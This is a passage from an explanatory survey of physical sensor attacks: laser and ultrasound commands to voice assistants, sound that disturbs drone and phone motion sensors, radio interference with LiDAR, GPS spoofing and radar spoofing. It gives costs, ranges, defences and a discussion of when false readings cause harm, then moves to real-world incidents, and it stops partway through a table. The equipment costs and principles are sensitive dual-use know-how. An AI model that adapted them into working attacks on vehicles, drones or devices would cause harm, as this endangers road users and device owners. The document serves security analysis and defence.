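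Sugawara's team also built a low-cost version. The laser was again the cheapest part, at 18 dollars for three pointers, and a headphone amplifier cost 30. The most expensive part was the driver, which makes the laser's current follow the sound. The laboratory drivers in the main experiments cost about 1,500 dollars, and the researchers name an alternative for about 300. The total is about 350 or 1,550 dollars, depending on the driver, and they do not specify which one they used in the low-cost test. This setup worked from 15 metres with the pointer's own lens and from 110 metres with the telephoto lens, which is not included in the total.

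The effect of a command depended on what the owner had connected to the assistant. Smart speakers carried out most commands from any voice, including commands to open a garage door. One smart lock required a PIN but allowed unlimited attempts, so an attacker could try every four-digit PIN in 36 hours, at 13 seconds per attempt. The researchers could unlock a connected Ford and start its engine, but the engine stopped as soon as someone shifted out of "Park". Phones checked for the owner's voice, but only in the wake word ("Hey Siri", for example). The researchers found a synthetic voice that passed this check on each of the three phones and the tablet they tested.

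The simplest fix is a cover that blocks light but lets sound travel around it. Software can also compare a device's microphones, since speech reaches all of them and a narrow laser beam reaches only one. An attacker could defeat this check with several lasers or a wide beam. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes detecting traces that the laser leaves in the recording.

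### Commands in ultrasound

Ultrasound, which starts at about 20 kilohertz, can also carry speech into a microphone without precise aim. A phone's microphone should not pick up ultrasound, and a filter behind it removes any that gets in. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) exploited a flaw that takes effect before the signal reaches the filter.

Ideally, a microphone's output would be proportional to the incoming sound *s*. Real microphones add a small term that depends on its square:

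output = *A* × *s* + *B* × *s*²

The attacker takes a recorded command *m* and uses it to vary the loudness of a steady ultrasonic tone, so that *s* = (1 + *m*) × tone. Squaring the tone produces a constant and a second tone at twice the frequency. Apart from ultrasound, the squared term therefore becomes:

(*B* / 2) × (1 + 2*m* + *m*²)

The middle part, 2*m*, is the original command at its normal pitch. The last part distorts it slightly. The filter removes the remaining ultrasound but lets the command through, because the command's signal is now in the audible frequency range.

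Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models with seven speech recognition systems, and the attack worked on nearly all of them. The range depended mainly on the microphone. An iPhone 4s recognised commands from up to 175 centimetres away, but an iPhone 7 Plus only from up to 18. An Audi's voice control responded from up to 10 centimetres, so the attacker would practically need to be in the car. Background noise also made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in an office, but in only 30 percent of attempts with recorded street noise.

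The portable version is advertised at less than 3 dollars, which covers an amplifier, an ultrasonic transducer (a small speaker for ultrasound) and a battery, but not the smartphone that produced the signal. Most phones at the time could not generate suitable ultrasound, so the researchers used a Galaxy S6 Edge, which supports an unusually high audio sampling rate. The phone alone worked from 2 centimetres away, and the added parts extended the range to 27 centimetres. The longest range, 175 centimetres, came from a separate bench setup with a laboratory signal generator, a power amplifier and a high-quality ultrasonic speaker.

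Song and Mittal independently achieved similar results the same year in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017). Their attack worked on an Android phone 3 metres away in every attempt, and on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away in 80 percent of attempts.

More power extends the range but also makes the attack audible to people nearby, because a loudspeaker has the same flaw as the microphone and produces an audible version of the command when it plays the ultrasound loudly. Another group avoided much of this sound by dividing the signal among 61 speakers. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen give the range as 7.6 metres with a 6-watt source. That is still a small fraction of the range of a laser pointer with a good lens, and a closed window reduces it further.

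Researchers have continued to work on this limit. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent the ultrasound through solid material instead of air, so the attack can get past barriers and work over longer distances. Their software adjusts the command to the distance and the material, because different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds and would otherwise arrive out of step. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes a portable device that uses metamaterials, whose structure controls how sound passes through them.

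The flaw still existed eight years after DolphinAttack, although better microphones can largely prevent the attack. In the 2017 tests, the iPhone 6 Plus recognised no full commands and responded to its wake word only from 2 centimetres. *MetaGuardian* (2025) says that changing commercial microphones or adding external filters is difficult in practice, and proposes a metamaterial as protection. The defence in SUAD plays its own ultrasound, which disrupts hidden commands without affecting normal speech. Software can also look for distortion in the recording. The detector that Zhang and colleagues tried sorted all 14 test recordings correctly, but this is a very small sample, and every recording was of the same two words.

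### Sound that shakes a motion sensor

Drones, phones and vehicles use gyroscopes to measure rotation and accelerometers to measure changes in speed. The common MEMS versions contain a tiny mass on springs. Like a swing, the mass has a resonant frequency at which small, regular pushes build into a large movement. Sound at this frequency can shake the mass even when the device is still.

Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, played sound at 15 gyroscope models, and seven resonated. They then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small Bluetooth speaker 10 centimetres above the gyroscope on each. The first drone crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software calculated each rotor's speed partly from the gyroscope's output, without checking whether that output was plausible. During the attack the rotors jumped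 between their minimum and maximum speeds.

The second drone kept flying normally because sound affected its gyroscope only for rotation around the vertical axis, which a magnetometer (an electronic compass) also measured. A backup sensor for tilt is harder to provide, because a drone has to correct tilt very quickly and the sensor would have to be fast as well as accurate. PX4, a widely used flight control program, makes 400 corrections a second, according to the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues.

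A speaker attached to the drone is not a realistic attack, so Son's team calculated how far away a stronger source could be. The sound level falls with distance *d*, in metres, from its level at 1 metre:

level at *d* = level at 1 metre − 20 × log₁₀(*d*)

Long-range loudspeakers made for police and military use reach 140 decibels at 1 metre. At 37.6 metres, the sound would still be 108.5 decibels, which the researchers considered enough to bring the drone down. The Bluetooth speaker used in the experiment produced 113 decibels. If that was measured at 10 centimetres, its sound would drop below 108.5 decibels beyond about 17 centimetres, and matching the long-range loudspeakers would take about 50,000 times as much acoustic power. The researchers calculated the 37.6-metre range but did not test it on a flying drone.

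Two years later, *WALNUT*, by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, showed that sound can control an accelerometer's output as well as disrupt it. One method relies on digital sensors taking readings at fixed intervals. For example, if a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and sound shakes the mass inside it 3,000 times a second, the mass completes exactly three vibrations between readings. Every reading catches the mass in the same position, so the software receives a constant acceleration that doesn't exist. At 3,001 vibrations a second, the false acceleration would rise and fall once a second.

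A filter should remove such fast vibrations before the sensor takes its readings, but many filters were too weak. In other sensors, the vibration overloaded the amplifier, which cut off the peaks more on one side than the other and so shifted the average. Of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, 15 were vulnerable to the first method and 13 to the second.

Sound from a 5-dollar speaker made a Fitbit activity tracker count 3,000 false steps an hour. In another test, a smartphone played a prepared music file through its own speaker, and the sound changed the readings of the phone's accelerometer, which an app was using to steer a toy car. An attacker would need no equipment for this, only a way to get the victim to play the file.

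The 5 dollars covered only the cost of the speaker. An attacker also has to supply it with a signal and find the sensor's resonant frequency. Trippel and colleagues assume that the attacker finds this frequency by taking apart and studying an identical device. In their tests on individual sensors, the speaker hung 10 centimetres above the sensor and had a separate amplifier.

Software can stop the first method by taking readings at random times, so that the mass is not in the same position each time. It can also take readings in pairs, half a vibration apart, and average them to cancel out the vibration. Neither change helps when the amplifier is overloaded, so stopping the second method requires better hardware.

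Other researchers soon applied the same effect to more products. *Sonic Gun to Smart Devices*, a 2017 presentation at the Black Hat USA security conference, demonstrated it on a DJI drone, a hoverboard, a virtual reality headset and an iPhone 7. In 2021 Xiaoyu Ji and colleagues used sound to attack cameras, in a method they called Poltergeist. A camera with image stabilisation measures its own shaking and moves the lens to compensate. Sound at the motion sensor's resonant frequency makes the camera compensate for movement that isn't happening, which blurs the picture. Detection software may then miss an object, misidentify it, or report one that isn't there. The attacker doesn't need to shine light into the lens, but the method works only on cameras with this kind of stabilisation.

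### Radio waves in a LiDAR's wiring

Laser attacks on LiDAR have to reach its light detector. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead used radio waves, which induce voltages in wiring, to disturb the electronics behind the detector. They tested five commercial LiDARs and achieved four effects.

The mildest effect was an error of up to 10 centimetres in the measured distances. This hardly affected car detection, since five detection networks kept more than 92 percent of their normal precision. A stronger disturbance erased some or all of the points. The third effect exploited the LiDAR's safety system, which monitors the motor, the temperature and the power supply. False signals from these monitors could make the LiDAR shut down and stay off until someone restarted it. For the fourth effect, the researchers shaped the radio signal like an echo and timed it to the LiDAR's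 pulses. They injected more than 16,000 false points into a VLP-16, the spinning LiDAR used in many of the laser experiments, and could also arrange false points in the shape of a pedestrian.

The antenna was much easier to aim than a laser. From 1 metre away, it could point 35 degrees to the side and still hide a car from the detection software. But its range was much shorter. The attack hid the car from at most 5.5 metres away, and worked from every direction only within 1.5 metres. To shut down a LiDAR, the antenna had to be within 30 centimetres of one model and 50 centimetres of another. Jin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hold the antenna near a vehicle waiting at a red light, and the LiDAR would stay off when the vehicle drove away.

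The attackers also tried the removal attack on a VLP-16-equipped car moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour. When they drove close to it, the software failed to detect their car in 436 of 500 frames. When they waited at the roadside while it turned, the software failed in 167 of 200 frames. They attacked from within 4 metres. The tests did not include a commercial automated vehicle, whose other sensors might have detected the attackers' car anyway.

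The team found these effects by trying about 3,000 frequencies with a laboratory signal generator and a powerful amplifier. Once they knew which frequencies worked, they replaced this equipment with two cheaper versions.

| Component | 168-dollar version | 2,300-dollar version |
|---|---|---|
| Signal source | $25 | $2,160 |
| Amplifier, 50 watts | $128 | $128 |
| Antenna | $15 | $15 |
| Effects on the VLP-16 | Distance errors, removal, shutdown | All four |

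This attack costs less to repeat than to develop. The cheap amplifier covers too narrow a range of frequencies to search for a LiDAR's weak frequency, but it is enough to repeat the attack once that frequency is known. A different LiDAR model may require a new search.

Equipment for controlling the LiDAR's data cost more than ten times as much as equipment for disrupting it. The amplifier accounts for three-quarters of the price of the cheaper version. In the 2,300-dollar version, 94 percent goes to a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio whose signal is generated by a computer program. Creating false points requires a carefully shaped signal, which the 25-dollar source cannot produce. The bench version of this attack also used a light detector to follow the LiDAR's pulses, which the 2,300-dollar price doesn't include.

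Amplifiers powerful enough for these short distances are still affordable, but the power needed rises with the square of the distance. If 50 watts hides a car from 5.5 metres, the same antenna would need about 5,000 watts at 55 metres, which a 128-dollar amplifier can't supply. A more directional antenna would need less power, but it would be larger and need more careful aiming, so the attack would lose its main advantage over a laser. The ranges above come from the bench equipment, and the cheaper versions may not match them.

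Shielding and better filters would protect the wiring but make the LiDAR more complex and expensive. All five models had passed the usual tests for electromagnetic interference, so Jin and colleagues suggest updating the test standards.

### False satellites

Satellite positioning receivers have to detect an extremely weak radio signal. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth, and roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts of each signal reaches a receiver's antenna, so a small transmitter nearby can easily produce a stronger signal there.

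A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. An attacker can calculate the signals it would receive at another place and transmit them. If the receiver switches to the false signals, it reports the false position. The format of civilian GPS signals is public, and they carry no cryptographic signature, so a software-defined radio can generate them without reverse engineering.

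In 2018 Kexiong Zeng and colleagues built a portable GPS spoofer for about 223 dollars from a software-defined radio, a Raspberry Pi, a battery and an antenna. The radio was the most expensive part. The spoofer needed no power amplifier and worked from about 40 to 50 metres away, far enough to follow a car in traffic.

A driver would notice an instruction to turn where there is no road, so the team supplemented the hardware with software that searched the map for a false position and route whose turns matched the real streets. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 participants followed the altered directions to the wrong destination. The spoofer's price does not include this software or the car that has to stay near the victim.

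These results concern people following a navigation app. An automated car needs a position accurate enough to identify its lane, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that such cars therefore rely heavily on sensor fusion. For example, a car may combine satellite positioning with cameras that compare the surroundings with a detailed map, so a false satellite position conflicts with the other data. Drones and small ground robots often have no detailed map, and many get their overall position from satellites, so the same 223-dollar device may be more dangerous to them.

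Receivers can look for sudden jumps in position or signal strength. Galileo, the European satellite system, has added digital signatures to its civilian navigation messages, so receivers that check them can reject forged messages. Signatures don't completely protect the signals' arrival times, though, so an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

### Changing what a radar measures

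Most automotive radars transmit a wave whose frequency rises steadily and then starts again. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference *g* between the two gives the distance:

*d* = *c* × *g* / (2 × *r*)

Here *c* is the speed of light and *r* is the rate at which the frequency rises. Suppose it rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond. An echo from a car 45 metres away returns after 0.3 microseconds, so the difference is 6 megahertz. If an attacker lowers the frequency of the returning wave by another 2 megahertz, the radar calculates a distance of 60 metres.

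Rohith Reddy Vennam and colleagues used this principle in mmSpoof, presented in 2023. Their device reflects the radar's wave and shifts its frequency. The false echo automatically follows the radar's timing, so the attacker does not need the precise synchronisation that makes LiDAR spoofing difficult. The attacker can change both the distance and the speed that the radar reports by choosing the right frequency shift.

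MadRadar, which David Hunt and colleagues presented in 2024, attacks radar by transmitting its own signal. It first estimates the radar's settings from the signal it receives, so the attacker doesn't need to know them in advance. It can then add false objects, hide real ones or make them appear to move. The researchers built a working prototype with software-defined radio.

Attacking a radar takes relatively little power. The radar's wave weakens on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. A signal transmitted directly at the radar makes only one trip, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. When the distance doubles, the real echo becomes 16 times weaker, while the attacker's signal becomes only four times weaker.

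The frequency is the larger obstacle. Automotive radars in most countries operate at around 77 gigahertz, more than ten times the maximum frequency of the $2,160 radio used in PhantomLiDAR. An attacker therefore has to either add electronics to convert the signal or adapt a radar module, and also needs enough bandwidth to imitate the rising wave. The radio may be a commodity product, but its price doesn't cover everything needed for a working attack on a car's radar.

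### Stated prices and ranges

The table covers the attacks in this section with a known price. Prices are in US dollars.

| Attack | Stated price | What the price leaves out | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Commands, low-cost version | 348 with the cheaper driver | Laptop, telephoto lens | 15 m, or 110 m with the lens |
| DolphinAttack, portable version | Less than 3 | Smartphone that generates the signal | 27 cm |
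| WALNUT, speaker only | 5 | Signal source, identical device to study | 10 cm in tests on individual sensors |
| PhantomLiDAR, without false points | 168 | Bench equipment that found the weak frequencies | Up to 5.5 m for hiding a car and 50 cm for shutdown, both with bench equipment |
| PhantomLiDAR, with false points | 2,300 | The same bench equipment, light detector for timing | Removal and shutdown as above |
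| Portable GPS spoofer of 2018 | 223 | Route software, car to follow the target | 40 to 50 m |

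## When a false reading becomes dangerous behaviour

The prices and ranges above are for deceiving a sensor. Doing so endangers people only if the false data makes the machine move wrongly in a place where that movement does harm. Few experiments have followed an attack that far. In one that did, Sato's small vehicle running Autoware drove into a mock car at walking pace. Other researchers tried published traffic-sign attacks on four commercial cars, and only two of 30 combinations worked. Combining several sensors should make many attacks harder, but researchers have seldom tested how much harder. Some attackers also just want the machine to stop, and they can succeed if it stops whenever its sensors disagree.

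### Five conditions after the sensor

Suppose an attacker at the roadside injects a false pedestrian into the LiDAR data of passing automated cars, and the false points appear as intended in 90 percent of attempts. Five more conditions must hold before the attack hurts anyone. The detection software has to classify the points as a pedestrian. The tracker has to keep the pedestrian over several frames. Sensor fusion has to accept the LiDAR detection even though the cameras show an empty road. The planner has to brake hard instead of slowing gently or steering around the pedestrian. Finally, the hard braking has to cause harm, for example because a lorry is following too closely.

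| Condition | Chance, if all earlier conditions hold | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| False points appear in the LiDAR data | 90% | 90% |
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 80% | 72% |
| Tracker keeps the pedestrian | 70% | 50% |
| Fusion does not overrule the LiDAR | 30% | 15% |
| Planner brakes hard | 60% | 9% |
| Hard braking causes harm | 10% | 0.9% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how an attack that fools the sensor 90 percent of the time can cause harm in only one of 110 attempts. The attacker can improve some of these odds without better equipment. If he waits until a lorry is close behind the car, the last condition might hold half the time instead of a tenth, raising the overall chance of harm to 4.5 percent.

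He can also try again. If each attempt has the same chance *P* of causing harm, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ

With *P* at 0.9 percent, 77 passing cars give him a slightly better than even chance, and 200 cars give him 84 percent.

Attempts are not always independent. The 30 percent for fusion could mean that every car accepts the false pedestrian three times in ten, or that three in ten car models always accept it and the others never do. The difference doesn't affect the attacker's chances in mixed traffic, but it matters a lot against a fleet of identical robotaxis, because in the second case the whole fleet is either vulnerable or immune. If he doesn't know which, his chance of succeeding at least once in 77 attempts is 27 percent instead of 50, and no number of attempts can raise it above 30.

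### How long a false object has to last

In their 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues examined 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they drew a graph that leads from the attacker's signal, through errors in successive modules, to a physical result, and noted what must be true for one error to cause the next. They graded errors as low, medium or high instead of assigning probabilities, so the graphs show where an attack can fail but not how often it does.

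Whether a false reading becomes dangerous depends largely on whether it persists from frame to frame. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, so a removal attack has to hide the object repeatedly. A false object has to last until the software treats it as a real obstacle. It also has to appear close to the vehicle, because a planner is unlikely to brake hard for something far away. Close false objects are the hardest to create on LiDAR, since a real object nearby returns a dense group of points. Zhang and colleagues consider false objects within 5 metres especially difficult on modern LiDARs.

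They suggest that the attacker could instead inject a false moving object at medium range, so that the vehicle's prediction module extends the object's path into the vehicle's lane. The planner might then brake hard to avoid the predicted collision. But the false object would have to move smoothly over many frames, and Petit's false walls did not keep the same object number for even half a second.

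Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated what happens when such errors reach a car's emergency brake. They inserted the errors after the detector, so their results do not show whether an attacker could cause them. The simulated car braked when the time to collision (the distance to an object divided by the closing speed) fell below 1.2 seconds. At 90 kilometres per hour, that means a stationary object less than 30 metres ahead.

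Very short errors could cause accidents. When the car ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the simulated vehicle hit it in 27.3 percent of runs, compared with none when there were no errors. The software treated the car as a new object when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A false obstacle caused emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the obstacle had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. This fits the road test by Bhupathiraju's team, in which half a second of false distance data triggered an emergency brake.

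The exact percentages may be unreliable. Ganiuly and colleagues report that the brake engaged in 6.1 percent of the error-free runs, but also that the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds in those runs. A brake set to engage at 1.2 seconds should not have engaged in any of them.

They then tried simple safeguards. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7 percent. This rule works well against brief glitches but less well against an attacker who keeps the signal going. If each frame has only a 50 percent chance of containing a false obstacle and the vehicle receives ten frames a second, there is a 79 percent chance that the obstacle will appear in three consecutive frames within two seconds. The rule also delays braking for real obstacles by two frames, or 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 90 kilometres per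 hour travels 5 metres.

Another safeguard slowed the vehicle whenever its detections became unstable. It reduced the collision rate for the disappearing car from 27.3 to 9.4 percent, but trips took 6.8 percent longer.

### What complete driving software filters out

Researchers often test attacks on a detector, a tracker and a predictor that they have connected themselves. Complete driving systems contain further rules that can stop an attack, as Zhang and colleagues show with Baidu Apollo. Several published attacks cause errors in a neural network that predicts how other vehicles will move. Apollo uses that network only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it bases its predictions mainly on the lanes. Apollo also smooths the measured positions before making a prediction, and it may skip prediction for an object that is barely moving. One attack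 made a predictor forecast that a parked car would drive off, but Apollo would not have predicted any movement for that car.

Extra rules can also create weaknesses. Apollo and Autoware track cars and motorcycles with different settings, and are less likely to match a new detection to a track of another type. Zhang and colleagues tested how an attacker could exploit this, using recorded driving data and research software with a similar rule. They changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and dropped the old one, erasing the history the software needed to predict where the car would go. An attacker could therefore cause this failure without hiding or moving the car, by making the software misidentify it for long enough.

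Some errors become dangerous only in particular scenes. A false obstacle directly ahead can easily make the vehicle brake, but a missed traffic sign matters only if the vehicle would otherwise have obeyed it and other road users depend on that. Most demonstrations use stop signs, for which the danger is easy to see, and Zhang and colleagues found little work on other signs. If a vehicle has a detailed map, the map may also show where the stop signs are.

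### Published sign attacks on commercial cars

Traffic signs provide some of the best evidence from commercial products, because many cars display the signs they recognise on the dashboard, so researchers can see the result without access to the software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed speed-limit signs with subtle changes that consistently misled a commercial car under real driving conditions. The researchers designed the signs without knowing how the car's software worked, and presented this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system.

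In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work more generally. They tried published attacks on four commercial cars, in 30 combinations of attack and recognition function. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop sign recognition. The average success rate across all combinations was 6.67 percent.

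That average would mislead an attacker in the same way as the 30 percent for fusion in the robotaxi example. The two attacks worked every time on the vulnerable car, but on the others repeated attempts might never succeed, so the average does not mean that one in 15 attempts will work on any given car. Three runs are also too few to establish that an attack always works. An attack that succeeds 80 percent of the time would succeed in all three runs about half the time.

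Wang and colleagues identify a likely reason for the many failures. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory once they had detected it, so hiding the sign afterwards did not help the attacker. Suppose a car takes 30 pictures of a stop sign as it approaches, and a single detection is enough to store the sign. An attack that hides the sign in 90 percent of pictures succeeds for the whole approach with a probability of:

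0.9³⁰ = 4 percent

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that isn't there. If the software accepts his fake sign in only 10 percent of pictures, the chance that it stores the sign at least once is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96 percent

These calculations treat the pictures as independent. Consecutive pictures look much alike, so an attack that works in one will often work in the next, which would make the actual contrast smaller. Wang and colleagues derived new measures of success that take the memory into account. When they applied these measures, some claims from earlier papers did not hold up.

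The cars in this test drove at 5 miles per hour (8 kilometres per hour), so the camera took more pictures of each sign than it would in normal driving, which may have made hiding attacks harder. The team judged success by the sign display, so even the two successful attacks do not show that a car would have driven past a stop sign. The OpenPilot test with flashing light did not show a change in driving either, since the car was parked and only failed to display a path.

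### What a second sensor can overrule

Sensor fusion should help because an attacker who spoofs the LiDAR has not also spoofed the camera. How much it helps depends on how the system resolves conflicting detections. In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately. The system then projects the LiDAR's bounding box onto the camera image and checks whether it overlaps enough with the camera's bounding box.

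The simplest late-fusion rules show why a second sensor cannot protect equally against every attack. Suppose an attempt to fake or hide an object succeeds 50 percent of the time against the camera and, independently, 60 percent of the time against the LiDAR.

| Rule for accepting an object | Injection attack succeeds | Removal attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect it | 30% | 80% |
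| One sensor is enough | 80% | 30% |

Requiring two sensors to agree before accepting an object makes false objects rarer but real ones easier to hide, while accepting an object from either sensor does the opposite. Real systems also weigh the sensors' confidence and earlier frames, which makes the trade-off less stark, but sensor fusion is still not a complete defence. Khan, Islam and Hasan criticise studies that demonstrate an attack and then recommend fusion without testing whether it would stop that attack.

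Such tests are rare. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that researchers had evaluated only four on a system with fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies, of which seven examined fusion and only 15 included real-world tests. They attribute the shortage partly to cost, because researchers need equipment for every sensor they attack. Carmakers also rarely let researchers examine the fusion software in commercial vehicles. Zhang and colleagues report that benchmarks suggest fusion makes systems more robust when one sensor fails, but stress that this is not a guarantee.

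An attacker can sometimes defeat sensor fusion without controlling every sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that changes only the LiDAR data, in a region chosen so that the LiDAR dominates the combined result. Another attack uses a single physical object, shaped so that both the camera and the LiDAR fail to detect it, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise separate attacks on them. Satellite positioning has a similar weakness. Other sensors normally limit the effect of a false position, but their readings are less certain at some moments. Using recorded data, researchers found that false GPS signals timed to those moments could push the estimated position far enough to steer a car off the road.

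Fusion also depends on sensor data from the same moment. Zhang and colleagues directly edited a recorded scene to delay its LiDAR data by one second, and BEVFusion, a widely used research network that combines cameras with LiDAR, missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Other researchers have overloaded perception software with false objects until it fell behind, in some cases by more than eight seconds.

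A second sensor may not help even if nobody attacks it. In Hallyburton and Pajic's malware test, working cameras did not prevent the collision.

### A false object in both sensors

The most direct way to defeat a rule that requires sensors to agree is to give them matching false data. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, propose an attack that projects an infrared pattern for the camera and injects matching points into the LiDAR data. They built neither device, but simulated the attack by copying cars and pedestrians from recordings in KITTI, a public driving dataset, into 400 other scenes. They placed each false object 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle, with its image and LiDAR points in the same position. The detection software accepted 88 percent of the false cars and 83 percent of the false pedestrians, or 85.5 percent overall.

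This shows that the software has no further check once the camera and LiDAR data match, but not that an attacker could make them match. The false objects consisted of realistic images and points, which good detection software is supposed to recognise as objects. Khan and Hasan also report no comparison with false LiDAR points alone. Their software was based on PointPillars, a network originally designed for LiDAR points, so the points might have been enough without the images. The 85.5 percent is therefore the success rate for nearly perfect false data that have already reached the software, as in the second row of the invented table at the start.

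Building the two devices would be much harder. The LiDAR device has to meet its own nanosecond timing, and both devices have to keep pointing at the same imaginary place while the car moves. The attacker must also estimate how the camera and the LiDAR sit relative to each other, or the false points would miss the false picture. Synchronising the two devices is easier. Khan, Islam and Hasan, who describe the same attack in their review, estimate that the camera and LiDAR signals must match to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, and a hobby microcontroller can easily coordinate two devices that precisely.

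Each half of the attack also has its own obstacles. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so the projector needs a lot of power, and sunlight weakens the pattern. The LiDAR half requires injecting false points in a chosen shape, which Sato and colleagues could do only with the old VLP-16. The KITTI recordings come from another old spinning Velodyne LiDAR. On newer models, the false points would probably scatter and no longer match the picture.

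A coordinated removal attack might work better against newer vehicles, since flooding a LiDAR with pulses does not require exact positions and the attacker could blind the camera at the same time. Khan and Hasan did not test this. The vehicle would also probably detect that both sensors had failed at once, and might stop.

### When a stop is safe, and when it is the aim

Whether stopping ends the danger depends on the machine and where it is. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, not counting reaction time. A delivery robot moving at 6 kilometres per hour needs about 70 centimetres, even if it brakes only a third as hard. An attack that hides a pedestrian until the last 20 metres can therefore make a collision unavoidable for the car, but the robot would still have room to stop. At these speeds, an 1,800-kilogram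 car also has about 12,500 times the kinetic energy of a 40-kilogram robot.

The robot may be easier to deceive, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that cars add tracking, motion prediction and detailed maps, while ground robots and drones mostly just avoid whatever their sensors detect nearby. With fewer steps, they have fewer chances to filter out a false reading. If a robot treats written signs as instructions, as those in the CHAI experiments did, an attacker may not need to falsify a sensor reading at all. A slow robot can also endanger people indirectly, for instance by rolling into traffic or blocking a pavement so that a wheelchair user has to go onto the road.

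Many robots stop when their sensors fail or disagree. This protects people near a slow machine, but it makes an attack much easier for someone who wants the robot to stop, perhaps to steal its cargo or block an entrance. He can succeed without making the software recognise a false object or making the sensors agree. If he can blind the sensor in 90 percent of attempts and the robot stops in 90 percent of those cases, he succeeds 81 percent of the time. A failed spoofing attack may work just as well if the robot detects the inconsistency and stops. Better attack detection could therefore raise his success rate, unless the robot can continue safely with its remaining sensors.

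Forcing a car to stop can be harmless at a kerb but deadly in the fast lane of a motorway. The stop may also be the whole purpose of the attack, since Petit and colleagues list making the car pull over among their attacker's aims. An attacker might achieve this without deceiving a sensor, as Zhang and colleagues describe research in which real objects at carefully chosen places made planning software brake or take a detour unnecessarily. They suggest, but did not test on a vehicle, that an attacker could create the same effect with false objects beside the road, or keep a vehicle waiting at a junction indefinitely by injecting one false object after another.

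A drone cannot simply stop, because it falls if it switches off its motors. Its safest response is to hover, which requires working motion sensors and usually some way to measure its position, so an attack on those sensors also affects that response. Sound can disturb the gyroscope that keeps the drone level. Many drones also use a downward-facing camera to detect drift. Light projected onto the ground can give that camera false fixed points, causing the drone to drift while trying to hold still, especially indoors or close to the ground. Some flight controllers, such as the Pixhawk, contain several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so a single tone is unlikely to disturb all of them. Even a drone that hovers correctly has to land when its battery runs low, and an attacker who can keep it in one place until then has some control over where it comes down.

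## Who has used cheap devices against machines and people

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone outside research deceiving the LiDAR, camera or radar of a working vehicle or robot. People do use cheap lasers and radio jammers against pilots, surveillance cameras and satellite receivers, in some cases thousands of times a year. People also attack robotaxis fairly often, but they use traffic cones, eggs, knives and their bare hands.

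### The closest cases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI systems, includes an article about university researchers demonstrating how to hide obstacles from a LiDAR with a laser. The database's *Incident 853* is closer to a real attack. Someone reportedly blocked the sensors of a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco for a few minutes at night, with two passengers inside. In July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo in East Hollywood and pulled pieces off its LiDAR by hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026).

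Motorists have for many years used laser jammers against another kind of LiDAR, the police speed gun. The jammers cost hundreds of dollars. They detect the gun's pulses and send back their own, so the gun shows no speed. In 2018 an English court jailed a driver for eight months for using one. But a speed gun measures one car for a moment, and the driver carries the jammer on that car, so he has no trouble aiming.

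The lack of confirmed attacks on vehicles is weak evidence that none have happened. A missed pedestrian or a sudden stop can look like an ordinary software fault, and operators publish little of their sensor data. Still, robotaxis have now driven far enough for the silence to mean something. Waymo's cars have covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, as reported by Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. If attacks occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is:

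*e*^(−*r* × *N*)

This falls below 5 percent once *r* × *N* exceeds 3. If Waymo had noticed and disclosed every successful attack, the rate would probably be lower than one per 90 million miles, or one every five months at the company's current 4 million miles a week. That assumption is doubtful, so the calculation is mainly evidence against frequent attacks with obvious results.

### Laser pointers aimed at aircraft

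Pilots in the United States report thousands of laser strikes a year to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The counts up to 2024 come from the FAA's yearly table, and the 2025 count from its announcement *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). The latest figure is from Engadget's *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year* (2026).

| Year | Reported laser strikes |
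|---|---|
| 2016 | 7,398 |
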